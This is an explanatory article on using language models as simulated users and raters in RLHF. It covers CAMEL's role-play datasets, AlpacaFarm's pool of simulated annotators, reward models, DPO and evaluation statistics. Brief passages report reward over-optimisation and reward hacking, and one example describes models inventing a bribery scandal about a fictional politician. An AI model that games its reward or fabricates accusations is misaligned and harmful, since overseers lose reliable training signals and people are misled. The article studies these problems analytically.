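# Simulated human feedback: language models as stand-ins for human users and raters

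## What human raters supply and which parts a model can play

In simulated human feedback, one language model does work that people would otherwise do in training or testing another. A language model is a program that has learned to continue text. People write requests to the model being trained or tested, compare its answers and record which is better, and developers use those records to make the model more helpful or less harmful. A *simulated user* takes the human's side of the conversation, as in CAMEL, a 2023 framework in which two models in assigned roles prompt each other. A *simulated rater* compares the answers. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built a set of simulated raters to stand in for paid crowdworkers. How well either kind of stand-in works depends on what the people were contributing.

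### How a comparison trains a model

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a task that does not reward following instructions. The standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes who did what in training InstructGPT, an older OpenAI system. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers to requests, and the model learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers to further requests, four to nine at a time. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons.

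A preference label records a request, two answers, and which answer the rater judged better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and a range of models. Somebody asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. The label favours GPT-4 but doesn't record whether the rater liked the correct name, the warning or simply the full sentence.

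Labels alone are not enough for reinforcement learning, which generates answers in enormous numbers and needs a score for each. Collecting human judgements on all of them in real time would cost too much, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a second model that learns from the preference labels to give any answer a score. The link between scores and labels is usually the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

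$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1, the formula converts the difference of 2 into a probability of about 88% that a rater chooses A. Scores of 10 and 8 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. In this example, a label for A adds a small penalty (0.13, the negative logarithm of 0.88), while a label for B adds a large one (2.13) and so pushes training to narrow the gap between the scores or reverse their order.

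The assistant then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to the same answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues show that the assistant's own probabilities can replace the reward model's scores. An answer's implicit score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training. If the constant is 1, and training has doubled the probability of the winning answer and halved that of the losing one, their scores differ by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Under the Bradley–Terry model,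 that difference gives an 80% probability that the winning answer is preferred. DPO still needs a rater to supply the preference labels.

Over-optimisation is continuing to train a model after the quality of its answers has levelled off or begun to fall, even though the reward-model score meant to measure that quality is still rising.

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters would take more labels than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of the humans. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained much smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised against the small models while tracking the gold score, which rose and then fell. One of the standard measurements of what goes wrong in learning from human feedback therefore relies on a simulated rater. *Reward Hacking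 in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in DPO, which uses no separate reward model, and reports that it sometimes appears before training has gone once through the data.

Adding more labels improves results slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the attainable improvement grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence from the starting model. By the formula alone, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the ceiling by about 40%. This matters for simulated raters because their main attraction is that they can produce labels in bulk. The result also assumes that labels follow the true reward, with random noise at worst. A consistently biased judge is a harder case, because its extra labels repeat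 the same bias.

### Three jobs under one name

"Human feedback" covers three jobs, and in InstructGPT three different groups did them.

The user writes the requests and any follow-ups. For InstructGPT, the users were mostly OpenAI's customers, typing into a test page called the Playground, although the contractors wrote requests to train the very first models. Users determine which situations the model practices. Over 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, for instance. Each training episode ended after one answer, so nobody had to reply to the model. Stored requests are enough for that kind of training, but not for a conversation, where the user's next message depends on the assistant's last one.

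The rater judges the answers. The InstructGPT contractors were not the customers who had written the requests, so they had to infer what each customer wanted from the request alone. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Whoever writes the guidelines decides what "better" means. At OpenAI, researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. They told the contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also asked for answers that showed "epistemic humility", and later suspected that raters who followed this instruction had helped make the finished model hedge too much. When asked what happens if somebody fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, for example, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

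*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's tighter control over the rating criteria with a 2022 project at Anthropic, in which researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The Anthropic raters therefore helped define the criteria as well as apply them.

A simulated user replaces only the user. In CAMEL, the second model writes instructions but does not stand in for people rating the answers. A simulated rater takes over the judging, which requires no change to the training method. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes preference labels to an "oracle", which may be "a human labeler or a scoring model". The two substitutions can fail separately. An assistant trained on requests no real person would make has learned from the wrong situations, even if every judgement was sound. If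 the judge is biased, the assistant learns the wrong behaviour even when the requests are real.

Neither stand-in replaces the person who writes the guidelines, including the prompt that tells the judge what to look for. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a model applies them to pairs of answers. Coyne argues that such principles are specific enough to carry some of the designers' preferences, whereas the usual instruction to human raters, such as "avoid harmfulness", is too vague to carry any. If so, replacing the raters gives the author of the guidelines more control over the result. But no principle settles every case, and in the remaining cases the model relies on the meanings it learned for the words in pre-training.

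### Predicting people and teaching a model

A simulated rater can be used to predict what people would say, or to provide a good training signal regardless of whose judgement it reflects. Writing on the subject often conflates these two aims.

AlpacaFarm has the predictive aim. Dubois and colleagues want to learn cheaply which training methods work, and then use those methods with real human labels. They state that they are not trying to train a good model on simulated data. A judge wiser than the crowdworkers would be a defect here, because it would make the methods look better or worse than they turn out to be with people. A developer who uses a model's judgments to train a product doesn't have this reason to want human mistakes reproduced.

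Suppose a user asks for a short account of a historical event. Answer A reads well but gets an important date wrong. Answer B is plainer but correct. Eight of ten human raters miss the error and choose A, while a model judge catches it and chooses B.

The judge failed to imitate the raters, since it disagrees with the majority and with eight of the ten individuals. A faithful simulator would have chosen A, or chosen it about 80% of the time. But the judge may well have provided a better training signal than the people did. A reward model that fits the ten human labels will score A above B by about 1.39, which corresponds to the same 80% preference, and training will then favour fluent answers with wrong dates. A larger panel would not help, because if four people in five miss the error, the majority of a hundred raters will almost certainly miss it too.

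The judge's advantage is uncertain because the disagreement does not show who is right. If the judge had wrongly "corrected" a true date, the data would still show one model disagreeing with eight people, so somebody has to look up the date. Some of the eight may also have noticed the mistake and not minded it, because the rest of the answer served the reader better. In that case, the judge has applied a stricter standard than theirs, and whoever writes the guidelines must decide whether it is an improvement.

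Coyne's account of what raters' judgements are for helps to determine which label is right. If raters are extending the designers' views to cases the designers have no time for, the right label is the one the designers would have given, presumably B. Ouyang and colleagues describe their project in nearly these terms, as alignment to the researchers' preferences by way of the contractors. If raters are instead supplying evidence about facts, B is again right. If they are supplying evidence about what the community prefers, the right label is A, which received eight votes, and the judge's label is wrong.

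Coyne's remaining possibility is that raters have authority because, as a representative sample of the public, they are entitled to settle the question even if they get it wrong. Since that authority depends on who they are and how they were selected, even a model that predicted their votes perfectly would seem to lack the right to vote in their place. The public could keep its authority by setting the guidelines instead. Coyne describes a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative body of people chooses the principles and a model only applies them.

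### Why replace people at all

The most obvious reason to simulate raters is cost. Dubois and colleagues put the price of 1,000 simulated labels at $6 in 2023, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers cost. The expense of human labels also affects their quality. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, which hides the cases where contractors would have disagreed. Simulation is also faster, since a researcher can test a change to a training method without recruiting anyone.

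Repeatability matters more for research than for products. A second group of crowdworkers will not reproduce the first group's judgments, and Dubois and colleagues count this among the obstacles to comparing methods. Another laboratory can run the same model judge with the same prompt, at least while the provider keeps that version available.

Collecting human feedback also risks exposing people to models that are not ready for them. The InstructGPT contractors had a form on which to mark answers that contained sexual or violent content, encouraged self-harm, denigrated a protected group or gave harmful advice, and even the finished models sometimes produced sexual and violent text that nobody had asked for. The form is evidence that contractors were exposed to such content, but not that it harmed them. Still, a rater has to read whatever the model writes, and a user who talks to an unfinished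 model about a real problem might act on its advice.

Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Alignment* that some tasks are too hard for people to evaluate, which is a different kind of difficulty. Low cost and speed are reasons to use a simulated rater whether the aim is to imitate people or to teach a model. The difficulty of a task is a reason to use one only as a teacher, because a faithful imitation of people who cannot judge an answer will not be able to judge it either.

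## What CAMEL's conversations contribute to alignment data

*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) used gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, for both sides of its conversations. Each exchange yields an instruction from the simulated user and a solution from the assistant. For example, a user in the role of a stock trader asks for the libraries that a trading bot needs, and the assistant gives the commands to install them. Developers already use such pairs for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which InstructGPT learned to imitate sample answers written by contractors. The pairs are not preference labels, because each instruction has only one answer.

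For the AI Society dataset, gpt-3.5-turbo listed 50 roles for each side of the conversation and 10 tasks for each pair of roles, producing 25,000 conversations of at most 40 messages. Another dataset, Code, pairs a programmer with people from 50 fields. Published sizes for CAMEL vary with the unit counted. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) counts about 584,000 instructions, and *Training Data for Large Language Model* (2024) counts about 1.66 million dialogues.

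GPT-4 produced the Math and Science sets alone, without role-play. It listed topics and subtopics, then wrote and solved 50,000 problems in maths and 20,000 each in physics, chemistry and biology. Some of the sample items are visibly flawed. One physics solution correctly calculates the work done on a gas at constant pressure but calls the process "isochoric", which means constant volume. *Leveraging Open Knowledge for Advancing Task Expertise in Large Language Models* (2024) reproduces a chemistry item that asks for the name of the compound with the formula C6H12O2. The answer correctly points out that several compounds share that formula, and a person who wanted to know something would probably not have asked the question that way.

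### What the user's turns reveal

A conversation can contain feedback even if nobody rates anything. People tend to complain, rephrase or give up after a poor answer and move on after a good one. CAMEL's prompts leave little room for these reactions. The user model is told to send only an instruction and any input it needs, and the assistant must end every solution by asking for the next request, so a new instruction is little evidence that the last answer was good.

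*Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (Zhuge, Liu and colleagues, 2023), by a team that overlapped with CAMEL's, shows how misleading the next instruction can be. In one exchange, two models, one playing a gossip columnist, were asked to look for scandals about a made-up politician called John. The assistant invented a bribery scheme. The next instruction asked for details of the scheme, and the one after that asked for a political analyst's comment, which the assistant also invented. The paper presents the exchange as a warning about malicious use. Anyone who took the follow-up instructions as a sign of satisfaction would count the fabrication as a success.

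The clearest sign of satisfaction is the marker that the user model outputs to signal that the task is finished. Many AI Society conversations end without it, most often because the assistant has started giving instructions. Li and colleagues treat this as a role reversal and stop the conversation. Code conversations usually reach the length limit.

The marker also looks like a weak indicator of quality. When Li and colleagues stopped requiring the assistant to answer in a set format, or gave both models a plan of subtasks in advance, many more conversations ended with the marker. But there were also more empty replies, in which the assistant says "I will" do something and doesn't do it. The results don't show whether the same conversations account for both increases. If they do, the user model was marking tasks as finished when the assistant had only said it would do them.

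CAMEL's conversations include comparisons only when they use an optional critic, a person or a third model that picks one of several proposed messages. Choosing among three messages, as in the paper's example, would supply two preference labels, because the chosen message is preferred to each of the other two. These labels would be human or AI feedback, depending on whether a person or a model made the choice. Li and colleagues present the critic as a way to steer the conversation and report no model trained on its choices.

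### How people and GPT-4 judged the solutions

Li and colleagues did collect human judgements, but used them to evaluate CAMEL's solutions. For each of 100 AI Society tasks, they showed people the solution from the two-model conversation beside a single-attempt answer from gpt-3.5-turbo, without revealing which was which. Of 453 votes, 76.3% favoured CAMEL, 10.4% favoured the single answer and 13.3% were draws. GPT-4, as judge, chose CAMEL on 73% of the tasks and the single answer on 23%, with 4% draws. On 100 Code tasks, it chose CAMEL 76% of the time. People did not judge the Code tasks because code is hard to assess without running it.

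The human and GPT-4 evaluations both favored CAMEL, and the paper calls them "highly aligned". With draws excluded, though, CAMEL won 88% of the human votes and 76% of GPT-4's verdicts, so GPT-4 chose the single answer twice as often as people did. Confusion about ties may have affected the human figures, because the written guideline told voters to choose one solution, while the paper's main text describes an option to call the two equally good.

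Even matching totals would not show that GPT-4 votes as humans do, because two judges can produce the same totals while disagreeing about individual tasks. The results give only totals, which are compatible with GPT-4 matching a human vote anywhere from 49% to 87% of the time, assuming roughly the same number of votes per task. Two judges voting at random in these proportions would match about 59% of the time.

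A more serious problem with CAMEL's margin of victory is that GPT-4 edited CAMEL's answers but not the rival answers from gpt-3.5-turbo. CAMEL conversations are long and easy to recognise by their format, so GPT-4 first consolidated each one into a single answer. GPT-4 was told to extract the full solution and rely purely on the conversation, but a stronger model was still selecting and rewording the material. CAMEL's lead could come from the conversation, from GPT-4's editing, or from both. Passing gpt-3.5-turbo's answers through GPT-4 as well would have helped to separate the two effects. Telling gpt-3.5-turbo to think step by step made little difference, as CAMEL still won 68% to 28% in GPT-4's judgement.

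Length may also have helped CAMEL's answers. The prompt asked GPT-4 to rate the level of detail, the guideline for human raters mentioned comprehensiveness, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer longer answers that are no better. One published sample asks for a tool that suggests cuts for film footage. The single answer is a six-step outline that would fit almost any similar project. CAMEL's answer is probably more useful, though neither completes the task. It contains code for splitting a video into frames and tracking faces, but leaves the analysis and the suggested cuts for later development.

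A comparison in the appendix avoids the editing problem. Li and colleagues removed the rules about who instructs whom and how to format replies, ran the conversations again, and asked GPT-4 to compare solutions extracted from both versions. Solutions from the original prompts won 75% to 25%. Since both had gone through extraction, the rules probably made the difference, at least by GPT-4's standards. This is decent evidence for CAMEL's instruction-by-instruction format, but it doesn't show whether two models do better than one.

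Newer tests give little reason to assume that they do. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) groups CAMEL with AutoGen, another framework that began with a user–assistant pair. Across ten benchmarks, AutoGen running on Llama-3.3-70B averaged 53.8, while the same model on its own averaged 58.9. The comparison does not include CAMEL itself. In *MASBench* (2026), with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, CAMEL scored 6.67 on scheduling problems, compared with 41.67 for a multi-agent set-up configured for the task.

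### Fine-tuning on the conversations

Li and colleagues tested whether the conversations were useful as training data separately from how well they solved their tasks, since a conversation could do one without the other. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta that had no training in following instructions, on the AI Society, Code, Math and Science data, adding one domain at a time in that order. After each addition, GPT-4 compared the new model's answers with those of the previous one, on 20 questions in each of the first three domains and 60 in science. The table lists the wins of the model with more training data first, then those of the previous model, and the remaining comparisons were draws.

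| Data added | AI Society questions | Code questions | Math questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Society | 14–6 | 20–0 | 6–5 | 47–13 |
| Code | 8–8 | 10–9 | 7–8 | 40–19 |
| Math | 9–6 | 10–9 | 16–3 | 49–8 |
| Science | 16–1 | 11–8 | 5–5 | 49–2 |
| All four, against the original LLaMA-7B | 20–0 | 20–0 | 20–0 | 60–0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that each dataset improves the model in its own domain. The results for Math (16 wins to 3) and Science (49 to 2) are far too uneven to attribute to chance. But adding Code produced 10 wins to 9 on coding questions, which is no better than chance. AI Society's 14–6 result in its own domain is also less certain, since twenty coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time.

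The fine-tuned model may mostly have learned how to answer a question, though the paper describes the overall pattern as an "emergence of knowledge". Asked for the slope of a line through two points, the original LLaMA-7B restated the question, got as far as "is:" and stopped. The fine-tuned model worked through the formula and reached the right answer. GPT-4 gave the original model's answer a 1 and the fine-tuned model's a 10. Learning to answer questions may also explain why the model won 20–0 on coding questions after training on AI Society alone, before it had seen any of the Code dataset. Li and colleagues point out that programmers are among the AI Society roles, but a model that simply finishes its answers would also win many of these comparisons.

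Multiple-choice tests with fixed answers are a better check on knowledge. Fine-tuning the larger LLaMA-13B on CAMEL's data raised its average over four such tests from 56.1 to 58.0. The whole gain came from a 7.9-point rise on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A 2.0-point rise on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, was offset by falls of 0.6 and 1.6 on the other two. If the smaller model behaved similarly, its 120–0 win in GPT-4's judgement came with only a modest change in knowledge.

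No person took part in any stage of GPT-4's comparisons. OpenAI's models had written the training answers, gpt-3.5-turbo wrote the test questions, and GPT-4 judged which answers were better. If these models all favor long, numbered explanations, a model that learns to write them will appear to improve.

HumanEval tests models on 164 short Python problems and needs no judge, because it runs the code. LLaMA-7B trained on all four CAMEL datasets solved 14.0% of the problems in a single attempt (pass@1), compared with 10.5% for the original model and 11.0% for Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA trained on conversations that real users had shared. The lead over Vicuna is about five problems. The gap is much wider with 100 attempts at each problem, where the CAMEL model solved 57.9%, Vicuna 42.9% and the original 36.5%.

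CAMEL's data did help with coding. The result is weaker evidence that simulated users can replace real ones as a source of requests, because CAMEL's mixture included a dedicated coding set and 50,000 maths problems, which Vicuna's lacked. A fair test would match the subjects and the amount of data, and change only who wrote the user's turns.

### What later projects kept

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on how to build training data for reasoning models. It cites CAMEL's chemistry set as an example of questions that a model writes with little or no source material. For every question source tested, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote new answers, even where answers already existed. The best science sources were physics questions from the StackExchange forums and questions that a model had extracted from organic chemistry textbooks.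 In maths, the best model-written set scored 58.8 and the best human-written one 58.5, so synthetic questions were not a handicap in themselves. But GPT-4 wrote CAMEL's chemistry set without role-play, so its appearance in *OpenThoughts* is not evidence that the simulated user improves training data.

CAMEL-AI, the open-source community behind the project, still offers the 2023 datasets under a non-commercial licence, but its library now generates data in other ways. The *Datagen* documentation lists modules for step-by-step reasoning, for questions built from source texts, and for reasoning that a model criticises and revises. It also lists Self-Instruct, an instruction-generation method that the CAMEL paper cited as earlier work. In one tutorial, CAMEL-AI recommends taking reasoning traces from stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1. The step-by-step module still uses a pair of agents, combined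 with search and error detection.

The source of feedback has changed as well. CAMEL-AI now describes agents that improve through supervised learning or through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as testing whether a maths answer is correct. Where such a check exists, a developer doesn't need a simulated user to declare the task finished, but requests for advice or help with writing rarely have one.

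Simulated users remain common in training conversational assistants. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the dominant kind is still a model prompted to play the user, as in CAMEL. Some newer simulators, including *MIMESIS* (2026), learn from messages that real people wrote. Both kinds can respond to what the assistant says during training, which a stored CAMEL conversation cannot do.

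## How AlpacaFarm imitates a pool of crowdworkers

AlpacaFarm was the first careful attempt to copy raters' inconsistency as well as their taste. Dubois and colleagues built it to compare training methods within hours, before anyone pays for human labels. It takes its requests from existing datasets. Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre behind the project, said it was meant to address three obstacles to research on human feedback: expensive labels, untrustworthy evaluation and a shortage of working code.

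AlpacaFarm therefore succeeds if it ranks training methods in the same order as human feedback does. To test this, a researcher trains a model with each method on simulated labels and has simulated raters judge the results, then repeats the process with human labels and human judges. The models trained in simulation don't have to be good, and the best of them was no better than the model it started from when people judged it.

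All the training starts from LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model also used in the CAMEL experiments. Dubois and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 sample answers to follow instructions, then had it write pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers and simulated raters both labelled these answers. The researchers used another 20,000 instructions, without labels, for reinforcement learning.

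### Thirteen raters from three models

The simplest simulated rater is GPT-4 with a single good prompt. Dubois and colleagues tried this and found that it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. But it was much more consistent than people, and that consistency led to wrong conclusions about training methods.

AlpacaFarm uses a pool of 13 simulated raters. Five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differ in format, in the number of worked examples and in how many comparisons the model handles at once. One GPT-4 rater is instructed to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. Every rater also samples its output from the model's probabilities, so it may give different verdicts on the same pair on different occasions.

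AlpacaFarm suppresses some model behaviour that people don't show. The models tended to favour whichever answer came first, so the software shuffles the order. ChatGPT often declined to choose, replying that neither answer was better and it depended on personal preference. Dubois and colleagues made words such as "Neither" and "Both" less likely in its output, and had it write a short explanation before its verdict. The crowdworkers couldn't call a tie either. They could mark an answer as "slightly better", which they did about 18% of the time, but training treated these labels like any others.

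The thirteen prompts in the pool are not much like thirteen people, because raters that run on the same model tend to agree with each other and the choice of model accounts for most of the variation. The prompts also date from different stages of the project, and none of them describes a particular crowdworker. The simulated raters do disagree, as human raters do, but there is no reason to expect a ChatGPT rater and a GPT-4 rater to disagree about the same things as two crowdworkers.

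### Flipping a quarter of the labels

People also contradict themselves, through inattention or because a choice is close. To imitate this, the simulator reverses each training label with a probability of 25%. Suppose the pool prefers answer A to answer B with probability $p$. After the flips, a label favours A if the pool chose A and the label survived, or if the pool chose B and the label flipped:

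$$p' = 0.75p + 0.25(1 - p) = 0.25 + 0.5p$$

A preference of 0.8 becomes 0.65, and one of 0.2 becomes 0.35. An even split stays at 0.5, and a higher $p$ always gives a higher $p'$, so the preferred answer doesn't change. The same formula applies to agreement with the human majority, which should fall from 65% without flips to 57.5% with them.

Dubois and colleagues argue that the lower agreement doesn't make the noisy pool less faithful, because the flips favour neither answer and leave the underlying preferences unchanged. The flips do leave the same answer ahead, but they shrink its lead. A preference of 0.8 becomes 0.65, which reduces the lead in Bradley–Terry scores from 1.39 to 0.62. No preference can exceed 0.75 after the flips, so no lead can exceed 1.10, even when one answer is excellent and the other is gibberish. The noisy pool gets that comparison wrong at least a quarter of the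 time, though a person would rarely do so.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model has to be in proportion to the reward-model scores. Dubois and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones, a difference they attribute to the scale of the scores. Smaller leads probably help to explain this difference. They warn that settings tuned in simulation may not suit human data, so AlpacaFarm can help researchers choose a method, but they still have to tune it on human labels.

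The flips also explain most of the confusion about AlpacaFarm's price, which different descriptions put at 25, 45 or 50 times below that of crowdworkers. Reversing 25% of labels at random is equivalent to replacing half of them with fair coin tosses, since either way a label that had probability $p$ ends up with probability $0.25 + 0.5p$. The software uses coin tosses, which need no call to GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $300 for 1,000 labels. The same number costs $12 from the pool without noise, 25 times less, and $6 from the pool with noise, 50 times less.

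The figure of 45 compares the cost of a whole experiment, $70 with simulated annotators and $3,150 with crowdworkers. The $70 is roughly the sum of $60 for 10,000 noisy training labels and just under $10 for judging one finished model on 805 test instructions with the noiseless pool. The same number of crowdworker labels would cost about $3,240, slightly more than the published total, but the ratio hardly changes. Slides that Dubois and colleagues presented in October 2023 list different prices, $14 for 1,000 GPT-4 labels and $2,000 for 1,000 human ones. That is a ratio of more than 140, and the slides don't explain why the human price is so much higher than in the earlier calculation.

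The second halving of the price, from $12 to $6, comes from querying the models less often. But for a researcher who wants to know what the pool prefers, the total cost at least doubles. The flips halve the distance between a preference and an even split, so detecting the preference with the same confidence takes at least four times as many labels, at half the price each. The noise is worth paying for only if the aim is to reproduce the difficulty of learning from people.

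### How closely the pool matches the crowdworkers

Dubois and colleagues recruited the human raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Candidates first took a test of 25 comparisons on which most of the five student authors had agreed. The team hired the 16 of 34 candidates who matched the authors more than 70% of the time. During the project, the team also compared each worker's choices with GPT-4's. One worker agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, so the team removed that worker and all of their labels.

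Random clicking would produce 50% agreement on a two-way choice, so this may have been ordinary quality control. But the simulated raters then had to match people selected for agreeing with the authors and, in one case, for not disagreeing with GPT-4. Both steps make a match more likely. The paper later reports that the human results came from 13 crowdworkers and acknowledges that they may not reflect broader human preferences. The guidelines asked them to consider helpfulness, natural language, accuracy and their own aesthetic taste, and let them decide how to weigh these.

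Dubois and colleagues had four people label the same set of about 650 comparisons. One person's choice matched the majority of the other three 66% of the time. The simulated pool without label flips matched a majority of three people 65% of the time, and one of the GPT-4 prompts did so 68% of the time, slightly more often than a typical person.

These numbers are less impressive than they sound, because the human figure is low. PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page, which documents a later evaluation tool by the same group, includes a rule that always picks the longer answer and agrees with the human majority 62.2% of the time. By this measure, 13 carefully prompted raters are about three percentage points better than that rule. Correcting for chance agreement, which comes up later, solves only part of this problem, because the crowdworkers did tend to prefer longer answers, so the rule agrees with them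 more often than guessing would.

The simulated raters share people's preference for longer answers and lists. When answers differed in length, people preferred the longer one 62% of the time and the simulated pool 64%. When only one answer contained a list, people preferred it 69% of the time and the pool 63%. These preferences would be a concern in a product, but a simulator needs to reproduce them, since a method that wins with people by producing long, list-filled answers should win in simulation for the same reason. The simulated raters also favour the first answer and text written by the model they run on, biases that have no human counterpart.

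Dubois and colleagues also measured how consistent each source of labels was. They calculated the share of labels that differ from the majority of three other labels for the same comparison, so 0 means perfect consistency and 0.5 means the labels are no more consistent than coin tosses. They call this share variance, although it isn't the usual statistical quantity. A single GPT-4 prompt scored 0.1, the pool without flips 0.26, people 0.35 and the pool with flips 0.43.

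For human raters, variance is 100% minus agreement. The documentation on PyPI gives human agreement as 65.7% and human variance as 34.3%. For simulated raters, the two measures are separate, since a model can be consistent with itself and still disagree with people. Dubois and colleagues describe AlpacaFarm's variance as close to the human level. The pool's variance is closer to that level than the single prompt's, but the variance of the version used for training is about as far from the human figure as from chance.

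The measure also mixes differences between people with one person's inconsistency, which the design tries to represent separately through the 13 prompts and the flips. The repeated human labels come from four different people who each labelled a given pair only once, so the 25% figure is not an estimate of how often a crowdworker would reverse their own choice.

### Whether the methods finish in the same order

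Agreement about individual answers matters less to AlpacaFarm than agreement about training methods. Dubois and colleagues scored each system by its win rate, the share of the 805 test instructions on which judges preferred its answer to Davinci003's. Three of the methods they compared begin by fitting a reward model to the labels:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT.
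- Best-of-n sampling does no further training. The model writes n answers to each request, 1,024 in the main comparison, and returns the one with the highest reward-model score.
- Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on answers that best-of-n has selected.

Binary FeedME is simpler and has no reward model. It fine-tunes the model on the winning answer from each labelled pair.

| System | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
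|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuned on 52,000 sample answers | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 (the starting point) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| Davinci001 | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, without fine-tuning | 11.3 | 6.5 |

For each of the four methods that learn from preferences, the columns describe two different models, one trained on simulated labels and one on human labels. Each of the other six systems is a single model that both simulated and human judges assessed.

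The rank correlation between the columns is 0.98, where 1 would mean identical orders. Two adjacent pairs swap places, ChatGPT with PPO and the two fine-tuned models with each other. Some of the agreement is easy to achieve, since any sensible judge would rank GPT-4 above a model that can't follow instructions. Leaving out the four systems that Dubois and colleagues did not train lowers the correlation to 0.94, because one swap remains among the other six.

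Two of those six, the fine-tuned models, never used preference labels. Only the other four (PPO, best-of-n, expert iteration and FeedME) provide evidence that simulated labels can stand in for human ones when comparing methods. These four rank in the same order in both columns. That would happen by chance one time in 24, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

The size of each method's gain over the starting point is more informative than the ranking. PPO gained 10.1 points in simulation and 10.8 with people, so the simulation predicted its gain closely. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points in simulation but only 1.4 with people. FeedME made no difference in simulation but lowered the win rate by 6.4 points with people. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so this drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and a researcher working only in simulation would have missed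 it.

Dubois and colleagues didn't collect human evaluations for two further methods, Quark and binary reward conditioning, because both had underperformed during development. Skipping such evaluations is how AlpacaFarm is supposed to save money, but it left untested the most damaging mistake for a researcher, which is dropping a method in simulation that would have done well with people.

The simulated and human win rates for ChatGPT and PPO differ more than their swapped ranks suggest. Simulated judges put ChatGPT almost 15 points ahead of PPO, while people put it two points behind. Dubois and colleagues doubt that a small LLaMA model really outperforms ChatGPT, and offer a plausible explanation for the human result. They had asked ChatGPT for answers of under 1,000 characters, and the crowdworkers liked long answers. In a separate evaluation with a slightly different simulated judge and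 no length limit, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons with Davinci003, and the PPO model won 44% of its own.

Part of the gap may come from simulated raters favouring answers by the models that power them. ChatGPT powers four of the 13 raters and GPT-4 powers five, and both models scored about nine points higher with simulated raters than with people. Dubois and colleagues guard against this bias by using the same training data for every method they compare, but that doesn't help with ready-made models. Davinci003 powers the other four raters and also wrote the answers that all systems were compared against, so some of the favouritism should cancel out.

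AlpacaFarm also checked its test instructions against real requests. In March 2023 the group had put Alpaca, an earlier model, online for a week and collected about 300,000 requests from the public. They couldn't publish these requests, so they combined five public test sets to resemble them. Win rates on the public instructions correlated closely with those on 200 of the real requests, with an R² of 0.97. Simulated raters judged the answers in both cases, so the result supports the choice of instructions but doesn't show how people would have judged the answers. The 200 requests also exclude anything toxic, unsafe or personal, where people's judgements might matter most.

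### Why a consistent judge hid over-optimisation

Over-optimisation began early in the AlpacaFarm experiments with human labels. PPO performed best after 40 to 80 steps of a 390-step run, then got worse. Researchers using a simulator that didn't reproduce this decline would misjudge how long to train and overrate whichever method optimised hardest.

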